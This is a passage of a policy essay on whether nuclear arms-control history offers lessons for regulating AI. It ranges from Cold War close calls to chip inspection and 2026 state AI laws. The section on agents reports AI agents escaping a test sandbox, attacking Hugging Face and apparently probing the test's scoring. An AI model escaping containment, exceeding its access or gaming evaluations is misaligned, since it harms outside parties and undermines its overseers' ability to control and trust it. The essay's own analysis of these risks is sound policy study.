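The best-known explanation for non-use is deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Some writers now want to apply similar reasoning to rival AI projects. But deterrence cannot explain non-use before August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. Tannenwald thinks that a stalemate between the superpowers became a factor only in the 1960s, after leaders had passed up several chances to use nuclear weapons. That date may be too late, since Katzenstein puts the Soviet arsenal at about 200 nuclear weapons in 1955, enough to devastate America's European allies even if few of the weapons could reach the United States.

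Deterrence also did not stop governments from taking risks. Khrushchev made nuclear threats against Britain during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain was already calling off its invasion. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* reports that he became convinced such threats worked. Six years later he put missiles in Cuba, although by Katzenstein's count the United States had 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

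Fear of war helped end the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Katzenstein argues that by then both men feared an accidental war more than they feared each other. If so, deterrence made the two leaders careful, but it gave them no control over a malfunctioning bomb or a lost pilot.

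### A norm against use

Tannenwald argues that deterrence alone does not explain why nuclear weapons were not used, and that a taboo also emerged against using them first. By this she means a shared belief that using them is wrong, not just a record of non-use. The belief did not exist in 1945, when about 86 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. It developed partly through a 1948 UN definition that grouped atomic bombs with poison gas and germ weapons, and the protests against fallout in the 1950s.

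Her best evidence comes from American leaders who disliked the taboo. In October 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". That month Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. Dulles then spent years trying to persuade the public that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons. By May 1957 he accepted that world opinion was not ready for their use in local wars, and he feared that using them would make the United States look like a ruthless military power.

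Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and interest, object that such a taboo is hard to distinguish from prudence. A government that fears retaliation or the loss of its allies already has enough reason to hold back. Dulles's complaints are a partial answer, since he saw public opinion as an obstacle to something he wanted to do. They show that moral disapproval made using nuclear weapons politically harder, but not that it decided any particular case. Because they concern the United States, they are also weak evidence about why Soviet leaders held back.

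Other critics doubt that the belief is as firm as the word "taboo" implies. In a survey experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would back a nuclear strike if it seemed more effective than a conventional one. The result is better evidence about the norm today than in the 1950s, but it suggests that the norm could give way under pressure. Tannenwald herself allows in her earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), that luck played some part.

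### Goldsboro, 1961

In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a Sandia laboratory report from February 1961 that explains why neither exploded. The breakup pulled out the bombs' safety pins and started a sequence that normally required human action, but both bombs were set to "safe".

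One bomb came down by parachute and landed intact. Its arming switch stayed at "safe", which prevented a nuclear explosion. The other bomb fell without a working parachute, so its high-voltage battery never switched on. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts needed for detonation. The Archive first judged that this second bomb had come closer to a nuclear explosion, but corrected itself within days and said the intact bomb had.

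Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe at Goldsboro (Vermont Public, *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself*, 2013). The switch worked as designed there, but the same type had failed in other incidents. Three years before the accident, a briefing officer had assured Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

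### Two incidents on 27 October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby flew an American U-2 spy plane from Alaska toward the North Pole to collect debris from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. The National Security Archive (2008) reconstructs the flight from maps and official memos that the journalist Michael Dobbs found.

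Soviet fighters took off to intercept Maultsby at 11:56 a.m., Washington time. The American air defence command sent up two fighters armed with nuclear warheads to bring him home. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not learn that the plane was missing until 1:41 p.m., and told Kennedy four minutes later. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided for nearly an hour and landed safely in Alaska. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the plane could easily have been mistaken for a nuclear bomber.

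The records are good evidence that the president was not in control of events that afternoon, but not that anyone on either side was about to fire a nuclear weapon.

The evidence about the Soviet submarine B-59 is much weaker. It carried one nuclear torpedo, and American ships near Cuba, unaware of this, were dropping practice depth charges to make it surface. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes an account by Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept unit. In his version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted "We're going to blast them now!" while the submarine was still under water, but then calmed down, consulted two other officers and decided to surface.

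In a different version, which the National Security Archive (2022) takes largely from the commander of another submarine, the outburst came after B-59 had surfaced. American planes were firing past the submarine and shining searchlights at it. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

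None of the men who described an order to use the torpedo had witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but in his only known public talk about the incident, in 1997, he said only that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived and used his weapons, and did not mention his own part. Many Russian records of the operation are still secret.

Arkhipov probably calmed a frightened captain, but the known evidence does not establish that there was a formal vote or that the torpedo was moments from launch. The popular story is more definite. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", and Nautilus describes two officers wanting to fire and Arkhipov vetoing them.

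### How close were the calls?

Historians disagree about how much these incidents prove. Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in 2014 that the world had been lucky, because individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argues that no incident since 1945 came close to causing a nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also wary of nuclear alarm, but he treats the Cuban crisis as a real threat of thermonuclear war, arguably the last one.

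The dispute is partly about what counts as close. The Goldsboro crash came close to causing a nuclear explosion, but an explosion on American soil need not have led to war, since officials would soon have learned that one of their own bombers had crashed there. The U-2's flight might have led to war, but only if several people had then made further mistakes. It is reasonable to ask how many safeguards remained in each incident, but there is no exact number when the safeguards include a tired officer's judgement.

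Control and luck often both played a part. Arkhipov was a trained officer doing his job, but the operation involved four submarines and he happened to be on B-59. Armies and navies can train people to stay calm, but they can't ensure that the right person is present at every misunderstanding.

The list of known close calls does not help settle the question. Bennett points out that it is biased and incomplete because so much is classified, so it can give only a lower bound on their number, though some of the known cases may be exaggerated. Dean Acheson's verdict on the Cuban crisis, "plain dumb luck", seems too simple given how hard both leaders worked to end it, but it is easier to defend for the events at sea and over Siberia.

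### Warhead locks and the hotline

Governments acted to reduce some of these risks before treaties were in place. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very little to stop someone from taking off with them. Sandia's engineers were also worried. An October 1961 report, later published by the National Security Archive, considered deliberate unauthorised use as well as equipment failures and human mistakes. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code.

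The locks were meant to stop unauthorised use, so they did not solve the problem at Goldsboro, where nobody had tried to arm the bombs. Preventing an accidental explosion required safer designs. After further accidents in Spain and Greenland, American experts set a new standard in the late 1960s that the annual risk of an accidental nuclear explosion should be no more than one in a million for the whole arsenal. But in the mid-1970s Sandia could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were in a crash or fire, and it identified four types that needed urgent attention.

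Military commanders accepted safety measures more readily when those measures did not slow a launch. American missile submarines went without coded locks throughout the Cold War. A 1959 Sandia study described the compromise between safety and readiness as "playing percentages".

The hotline was a response to slow communication between leaders. During the Cuban crisis, important messages had taken hours to transmit, translate and deliver. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which opened that August. The agreement needed no ratification, and neither side had to give up a weapon. Chatham House warns that the popular image of the hotline can lead people to overestimate how well leaders would communicate in a crisis. A hotline would not have helped Kennedy at noon on 27 October 1962, when he did not yet know that a plane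 was missing.

These measures were easier to adopt than treaties, but they did not come much earlier. Locks came 17 years after Trinity and the hotline 18, and the hotline agreement followed directly from a crisis that could have ended in war. Presidential control was the only important safeguard in place from the start.

### What survival can and cannot tell us

Avoiding nuclear war during the wait for binding rules may have involved luck, and how much depends on the yearly risk. If that risk is *p* each year, the chance of avoiding war for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The NPT took effect just over 20 years after the first Soviet test, which was about 77 years ago.

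| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of no war in 20 years | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 93% | 76% |
| 1% | 82% | 46% |
| 2% | 67% | 21% |
| 5% | 36% | 2% |

Katzenstein attributes the lowest figure to the forecaster Nate Silver, as an estimate for large-scale nuclear war. The others are illustrations.

Survival is some evidence for the lower figures. If someone in 1949 thought annual risks of 1, 2 and 5 per cent equally likely, 20 years without war should have reduced their probability for the 5 per cent figure from 33 to about 19 per cent. That is useful evidence, but it is far from ruling the figure out. There was only one Cold War, and surviving it is compatible with every row of the table.

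A longer record without war counts heavily against a risk of 5 per cent a year only if the risk was the same every year, which it surely was not. Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war during the Cuban crisis was between one in three and even. A single crisis with a one-in-three chance of war, and no risk in the other years, would give the same odds of avoiding war as a risk of 2 per cent a year for 20 years. We could learn almost nothing about how dangerous that crisis was from the six quiet decades that followed.

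A selection effect is another reason not to treat survival as proof of safety. Anyone looking back will find no war that killed everyone, because such a war would have left nobody to look back. This matters less for the early 1950s, when the arsenals were probably too small to end humanity.

Engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents by breaking them into steps and measuring how often each step fails. Hellman wants to apply this method to deterrence, but he admits that this is harder than applying it to a nuclear power plant, because a crisis can vary in severity in countless ways while a cooling pump either works or doesn't. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger, which is a good reason to be careful with the low estimates.

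The uncertainty matters for anyone who would wait to regulate a dangerous technology. If the risk of nuclear war were 2 per cent a year, the chance of a war during a 20-year wait for rules would be about one in three.

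## Whether the conditions that helped late nuclear rules hold for AI

Late nuclear rules did some good partly because of conditions their drafters had not created. The nuclear cases suggest six such conditions. The hopeful argument requires AI to be similar enough to nuclear technology, which depends mostly on whether AI meets these conditions too.

| Condition | How it helped nuclear rules | AI in late 2026 |
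|---|---|---|
| A scarce, countable input | Inspectors could weigh uranium and plutonium | Partly met: chips are countable, but trained models are easy to copy |
| Slow, costly later acquisition | Even with stolen plans, a new nuclear state needed years of work and large plants | Met for training a leading model, but not for copying one |
| Few actors, mostly states | Two superpowers could agree on the NPT and press their allies to sign | Few leading developers, but they are private companies that sell widely |
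| A demonstration nobody could deny | Hiroshima put international control on the agenda within months | Not met |
| Harm that waits for a human decision | Leaders could hold back for decades without any law | Weakening, as AI agents act on their own |
| Enough time | Four years passed before the second state had the bomb, and 19 before the fifth | Doubtful |

The list comes from a single history, so it can't show that late rules need all six conditions. The Partial Test Ban worked without anyone counting fissile material, because other countries could detect the fallout from a forbidden test. The conditions also depend on one another. Fissile material is hard to make, so each new country needed years to build a bomb, which gave diplomats time to negotiate. A technology that doesn't meet the first condition will probably fail to meet some of the others.

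Writers disagree about how much of the comparison holds. The historian Niall Ferguson accepts much of it, and in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) he calls for the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject most of it in their AI Frontiers commentary, because they think a general-purpose technology such as AI differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for the analogy to guide policy.

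*The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a September 2026 Foreign Affairs article that Minval published in Russian translation, treats nuclear history as an inspiration but not as a template. It adds that the nuclear record is less impressive than admirers assume, because cost and American pressure ended many weapons programmes and the world came close to disaster several times. Hatz finds the same few differences between AI and nuclear technology throughout the 43 works she reviewed: AI is software, it develops faster, private industry leads it, compliance is harder to check, and no event has produced agreement about the danger.

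### Chips are countable, but models are easy to copy

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, known as its weights. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, but copying the finished model takes only a disk. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The accounting that nuclear inspectors use to look for missing material would also fail to detect a copied model, because the original stays in place. Inspectors would find no shortfall even if ten rivals had copies.

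Governments have had similar trouble with software and data, where export controls have historically fared far worse than on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*.

Chips are better candidates for control because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity, and heavy electricity use is what made inspectors suspicious of Iraq's plant at Tarmiya.

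Baker (2023) makes the most detailed case for treating chips somewhat like uranium, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He considers only rules on training large models, and assumes that mechanisms built into the chips would help inspectors check how the chips had been used. A government could try to cheat by diverting advanced chips to undeclared sites, running them there, or tampering with chips at declared sites, so inspectors would need ways to detect all three.

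Baker takes the likely objections in turn and asks whether governments overcame something as difficult in the nuclear case:

- *Secrecy.* Governments may not want to say where their data centres are. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
- *Cost.* Inspections cost money and interrupt work. By Baker's rough calculation, chip inspections would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections that states already accept, or less.
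- *Lack of precedent.* Nobody has the authority to run such a system. But every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, as the IAEA's did from rules for small reactors.

His optimism depends on preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check a chip without exposing the data on it. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend quickly once they had the political will.

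Baker also reports that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but it slightly overstates how reliable these systems are. It leaves out undiscovered failures. A government can also leave the strongest system, as Iran did when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and anything inspectors miss after that counts as a failure of a weaker system.

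Horowitz and Kahn's objection is weaker against a scheme this narrow. AI's many uses are a good reason not to license each one, but Baker's inspectors would check only large training runs and would not need to know about those uses.

The scheme is weakest after training, because inspecting a data centre comes too late once the weights of a model trained there are public. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues (2024), who favour controls on chips, concede two limits to the comparison with uranium. The first is that chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find. The second is that publishing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

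Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. One copy on one machine can do only a limited amount of work, and running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. Controls on hardware might therefore limit the damage a stolen model could do, though less so as chips improve and engineers find ways to run models with less computing power.

Copying also weakens the second condition, that acquiring the technology later is slow and costly. Someone who steals an AI model gets the finished product. The Soviet Union got a great deal of information about the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs and other spies, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium.

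Rivals may stay close even without such a theft. In a 2022 study that Hatz summarises, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spying undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. He concludes that AI developers with security as good as Los Alamos's would still leak key ideas at a similar rate, so rival teams would remain close behind. Ord therefore rejects plans to put off safety research until just before someone builds a very powerful system, because the leader would have almost no time to do it.

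His argument is strongest for ideas, which researchers take with them when they change jobs. Weights are easier to guard, because a company can keep them on a few machines. But losing them is worse, and a company that wants customers has to connect its model to the outside world.

### What would an inspector measure?

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, which rests on how much material a bomb needs and has remained useful for decades.

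The nearest candidate is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. An inspector could estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. If the amount needed halved every year, then five years after a treaty set its limit, a developer could match the models that had worried the negotiators with one thirty-second of the compute, far below the limit.

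Baker suggests updating the limit as methods improve. That would help, but a lower limit would cover more universities and ordinary companies each year. Inspections would become more expensive, and more people would have a reason to oppose them.

Inspectors could instead test the model itself. One of Baker's sample rules would require a developer to stop training if the model's offensive cyber abilities reached a set level on an objective benchmark. Such a test measures danger more directly, but it shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Someone else may later get it to do more with better tools or instructions.

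AI may also lack a single capability threshold like the Trinity test, which divided the time before the bomb from the time after it. An AI system might become dangerously good at hacking well before it could help anyone make a biological weapon, and experts might disagree about when it had reached either point. A legislature waiting for a clear threshold could keep believing it had not been reached.

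Some nuclear limits had no natural basis either. Nothing in physics required governments to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, and Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent shows how close a state can get to a bomb without breaking a safeguards rule. Governments can regulate AI with a somewhat arbitrary number if they have to, but keeping it up to date is harder because most treaties are difficult to amend.

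A related difficulty is telling permitted systems from forbidden ones. Hickey (2024), one of the works in Hatz's review, draws this lesson from the INF Treaty and argues that future AI verification will depend on making the difference visible. The general-purpose objection is strongest here, because a model that finds and repairs security flaws in a bank's software can also find them for a thief, and inspecting its chips would not show which it was doing.

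*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI with the unresolved 1963 dispute over how many inspections a test ban should allow. For AI, governments would first have to agree on what inspectors should look for.

### Private companies in place of governments

Governments built and still hold the world's nuclear weapons, but private companies build the leading AI models. Ferguson counts about five American firms in the lead and describes a second race between the United States and China, which has its own companies. The Foreign Affairs article adds that these firms have strong commercial motives and develop the technology faster than governments can regulate it.

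Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies to American presidents, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic can each decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. A president answers to voters and Congress, and officers may refuse an illegal order, but the executives, as Gibbons points out, answer to investors and have no democratic mandate. Companies also face courts and legislatures, but her comparison identifies the release of a model as the decision that most needs a check.

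AI's wide sale sets it apart from nuclear weapons more than its private ownership does. American nuclear planners require weapons to be safe, secure and under positive control, which they call "surety". AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Some also publish open-weight models, which anyone can copy and alter.

The Foreign Affairs article finds "no comparable analog" to this for nuclear weapons. The closest precedent is probably Atoms for Peace, but India needed many more years of work to turn that help into a bomb, whereas a downloaded model can be used immediately.

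Private leadership in AI also has some advantages for a regulator. American law binds American companies, whereas it could not bind the Soviet Union in 1946. If the five leading firms are all American, Congress could regulate them all without a treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons.

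Hatz finds that research on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic. Some of it borrows from reactor regulation the principle that developers should have to show their risks are below an agreed level. Other studies draw on nuclear liability law and its insurance requirements. However, early American reactor licensing gives reason for caution. The AEC had all the legal power it needed, but it still approved the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts because it wanted the industry to grow.

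Governments may feel even more pressure of this kind over AI. Kluth reports in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Gibbons describes how the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its own limits on using its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts have found the department's action unlawful.

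An international agreement on AI would need the United States and China to want the same thing. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and had a common interest in stopping everyone else from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would look like. Bargaining should be easier because few countries lead in AI, but in 1946 only two sides mattered and they still failed to agree.

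### There has been no AI Hiroshima

After August 1945, nobody could doubt that atomic bombs worked. According to the Foreign Affairs article, AI has had no comparable moment to turn fear into political action, so politicians have to win support for rules against a danger that still seems abstract. The article adds that waiting for such a moment would be too dangerous.

The harm from AI may never come as suddenly as the destruction of a nuclear attack. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, compares it instead to nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. A gradual harm is easier to ignore, and people can argue for years about what is causing it.

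The history of fallout gives some grounds for hope. Nobody knew how much harm strontium-90 did, but finding it in children's teeth still helped turn the public against atmospheric tests. A gradual harm from AI might also move governments to act if someone measured it in a way ordinary people could understand.

Hiroshima led to less regulation than the comparison suggests. The United States passed its first atomic law within about a year, but the plan for international control failed, and the NPT took more than two decades. Even a clear demonstration might therefore produce national laws quickly and treaties much more slowly.

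The closest thing to a demonstration so far is a series of break-ins by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to Gibbons, the agents built an unauthorised message board, divided themselves into teams and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They then found a weakness that let them escape and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for their task.

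Gibbons writes that OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Both accounts could be right if most of the agents never used the board.

The two accounts differ more on what the agents were trying to do. Gibbons says the agents solved a task the designers had thought impossible. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If METR is right, the agents were looking for a way to score well. That is less impressive than solving an impossible task, but it is no more reassuring.

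The attack can reasonably be treated as a demonstration because it happened outside the laboratory, to a company that had not agreed to take part, and independent investigators published what they found. It was also not an isolated case. According to the Foreign Affairs article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models that left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

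But the article also calls the meaning of these incidents ambiguous. It says they are unlikely to create lasting political pressure because they caused no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives. Responsibility was also less obvious than it was for the bombing of Hiroshima. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's incident report says that the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

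Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, is a closer match for the July break-ins. In both cases, experts misjudged what their creation would do, and the effects reached outsiders. Bravo did far more harm, yet it took more than nine years to lead to a treaty. The restraint that Gibbons and Kluth describe in September 2026 was mostly voluntary. OpenAI had delayed the release of its most advanced model, and Anthropic's head was urging rivals to slow down together. The break-ins are therefore better described as a warning that experts took seriously than as an AI Hiroshima.

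### Agents that act on their own

A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it or has an accident with it. Leaders could therefore avoid nuclear war for decades without a law against it, just by not ordering an attack.

The July attack happened without such an order. People at OpenAI decided to run a test, but none of them decided to attack Hugging Face. A norm against using AI as a weapon would not have helped, because nobody involved thought they were doing that.

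Nuclear weapons also carried some risk of detonating without a human decision, as the two bombs that fell at Goldsboro in 1961 showed. But that risk came from accidents, which are different from a search for a way past the safeguards. If a bomb has three independent safeguards and each fails in one accident out of a hundred, all three will fail together in only one accident out of a million.

If a sandbox has a hundred possible ways out, and its designers have a 99 per cent chance of closing each one, the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Hundreds of agents that try every route and share what they learn will probably find any that is open. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why safeguards good enough for a falling bomb may be too weak for a group of capable agents. Gibbons similarly concludes that surety looks much easier to achieve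 for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI.

Before an AI agent acts, humans still decide to train the model, test it and give it access to other systems, and they own the computers it runs on. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew what they had done. Lawmakers can regulate all of these decisions. But a safety rule for agents has to be in force before the test begins, whereas a ban on the use of nuclear weapons would have been in time on any day before someone used one.

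Deterrence is also less reliable when AI agents act independently. Kluth explains that two rivals who repeatedly face the same choice can learn to cooperate, which is roughly how the Cold War became more stable. He thinks AI is closer to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and may crash even if neither wants to. The Cold War had some of this danger too, as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed, but Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared war and could pull back. Threatening a rival government does not restrain an agent that has accidentally escaped from its owner.

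### Forty-nine months and four months

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, from the Trinity test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall, which is about a twelfth as long.

Both figures measure how long a leader stays ahead before others reach a similar capability. A rule meant to stop others from acquiring that capability has to take effect within that time. The American act of 1946 was fast, and it took effect about 17 months after Trinity. If a law followed the release of a dangerous AI model equally fast, and the four-month lag held, a comparable model would be available for anyone to download for more than a year before the law took effect.

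In other ways the figures are hard to compare:

- *Who catches up.* In 1949 the bomb spread to one more government. When an open-weight model catches up, it becomes available to everyone with enough hardware to run it.
- *What they catch up with.* The Soviet Union had a working bomb of much the same kind. An open-weight model may match a leading model's scores on tests and still be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks.
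- *How much it matters.* The first atomic bomb changed the balance of power. No AI model has yet had an effect on that scale, so a four-month lag behind today's models says little about how dangerous the spread of a transformative one would be.
- *How stable the figure is.* The 49 months are a historical fact about one race. Epoch AI's estimate could change quickly. Companies might stop publishing their best models, or a leader might use its AI to speed up its own research and pull away.

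If published models are only a few months behind the leading ones, the nuclear experience will probably be harder to repeat. Ord warned about rivals who learn a leader's secrets, but with so small a gap, rivals may not need many secrets.

Stafford and colleagues (2022), included in Hatz's review, built a model of technology races that combines the fears of an arms race with the rewards of a patent race. In the model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can even increase the risk if it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that a short lead both leaves less time to make rules and makes the leader less willing to wait for them.

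AI regulators do have one advantage in timing. Hardly any legislators knew about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima, so they could not have passed a law on it. AI research is much more public, and legislators have had years of warnings about systems that do not yet exist. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that officials often compare superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field, to the first atomic bomb. If that comparison holds, AI is still at the stage before the Trinity test, and legislators can pass laws now that their predecessors could not have passed for nuclear weapons.

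### If the first acquisition is decisive

These comparisons hold only if it still matters who gets the technology second, as it did with nuclear weapons. The United States gained a great advantage by getting the bomb first, but not enough to dictate terms to the Soviet Union, even before the Soviets had a bomb. Later acquisitions therefore remained dangerous, and the NPT could still help by preventing them.

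A transformative AI system might give its first owner much more power. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment discuss one way this could happen in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Some theorists think advanced AI could remove an enemy's second-strike capability by finding and destroying all its weapons at once, disabling its command networks or greatly improving missile defences. The first country to do this could have unprecedented power to coerce others.

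That would be extremely hard. The attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because a few surviving missiles could still destroy several cities. Rivals who saw it coming could also hide their weapons better or build more. But if the attack worked, a treaty to stop other countries from getting the same system would not protect those countries. It would only secure the winner's position, which is what the Soviet Union suspected the Baruch Plan of doing.

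If the first system escaped its developer's control, it could be just as decisive as one that stayed under control, but no one would win. Rules about who else may build such a system would then be irrelevant.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), as Hatz describes their work, propose dealing with this before the first acquisition by adapting the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. Each power would know that its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure, which might deter it from trying to gain dominance. The proposal is clearly dangerous because it depends on threats of sabotage between nuclear-armed states. But it would apply at the right time, before any state has the capability, which the NPT could not do because five states already had the bomb.

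The short lag between AI developers makes the first acquisition less likely to be decisive, because a leader only four months ahead would have little time to use its advantage. It also leaves almost no time to adopt rules against later acquisition. If a leader pulled so far ahead that nobody could catch up, there would be no later acquisition to prevent. Nuclear weapons fell between these extremes, because rivals needed years to build them and the first owner could not or would not stop its main rival by force. Rules against later acquisition are most valuable in that middle range, which transformative AI may never enter.

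## Which AI rules could still work after transformative systems exist

On 10 November 2026 New York opened a website where large AI developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the state's RAISE Act takes effect. From then on they must report any critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that give it good reason to think so.

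If the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened again on the same dates in 2027, OpenAI would find out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the attack met the legal definition of a critical incident, which is not certain, OpenAI would have to report it to New York by 23 July and to California, which allows 15 days, by 4 August. Hugging Face would have made the attack public on 16 July, so neither report would help stop it. Officials could still warn other companies and ask OpenAI what it had changed. This would be useful as long as OpenAI could still change its system and still had to answer their questions.

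### What would apply in 2027 and in 2032

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Comparing two assumed dates, five years apart, shows how much the timing matters for laws already passed.

| Rule | Applies from | If the threshold comes on 1 July 2027 | If it comes on 1 July 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports | January 2026 | 18 months early | 6.5 years early |
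| EU AI Act: power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | 11 months early | 5.9 years early |
| New York's RAISE Act: safety frameworks, faster incident reports, registration | January 2027 | 6 months early | 5.5 years early |
| Illinois's SB 315: similar duties | Start of 2027 | 6 months early | 5.5 years early |
| EU AI Act: duties on high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants | December 2027 | 5 months late | 4.6 years early |
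| Illinois's SB 315: first independent audits | Probably 2028 | At least 6 months late | About 4 years early |
| EU AI Act: duties on AI in products such as medical devices | August 2028 | 13 months late | 3.9 years early |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the start of 2027 as the effective date for the whole Illinois law, but auditors will need a period of compliance to examine before they can report.

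Most of the rules for developers of the largest models would be in force by mid-2027. The EU duties that would come too late mainly concern how other organisations use AI, so their absence would matter less for the first dangerous system.

The early rules are fairly weak, however. The American state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. In New York a developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains, but it doesn't need approval to release the model. The highest penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.6 per cent of the $500 million in yearly revenue at which the stricter duties begin. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that a group of business leaders called that month for government authority to halt the deployment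 of catastrophically risky models.

Every rule in the table would apply by 2032 if nobody repeals or postpones it first. The EU has already postponed its high-risk duties once. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. The new law drops many of the safety and testing requirements, according to a civil liberties group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

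Congress could also override the states. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would stop them from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, and her party takes control of both houses in January. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objects to the proposal's three-year limit on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A freeze that began in early 2027 would last until 2030, so on the shorter timeline the states could not respond to transformative AI for its first two and a half years.

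The laws' definitions would also become less effective over time. New York's act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but as training methods improve, increasingly powerful systems will fall below that threshold.

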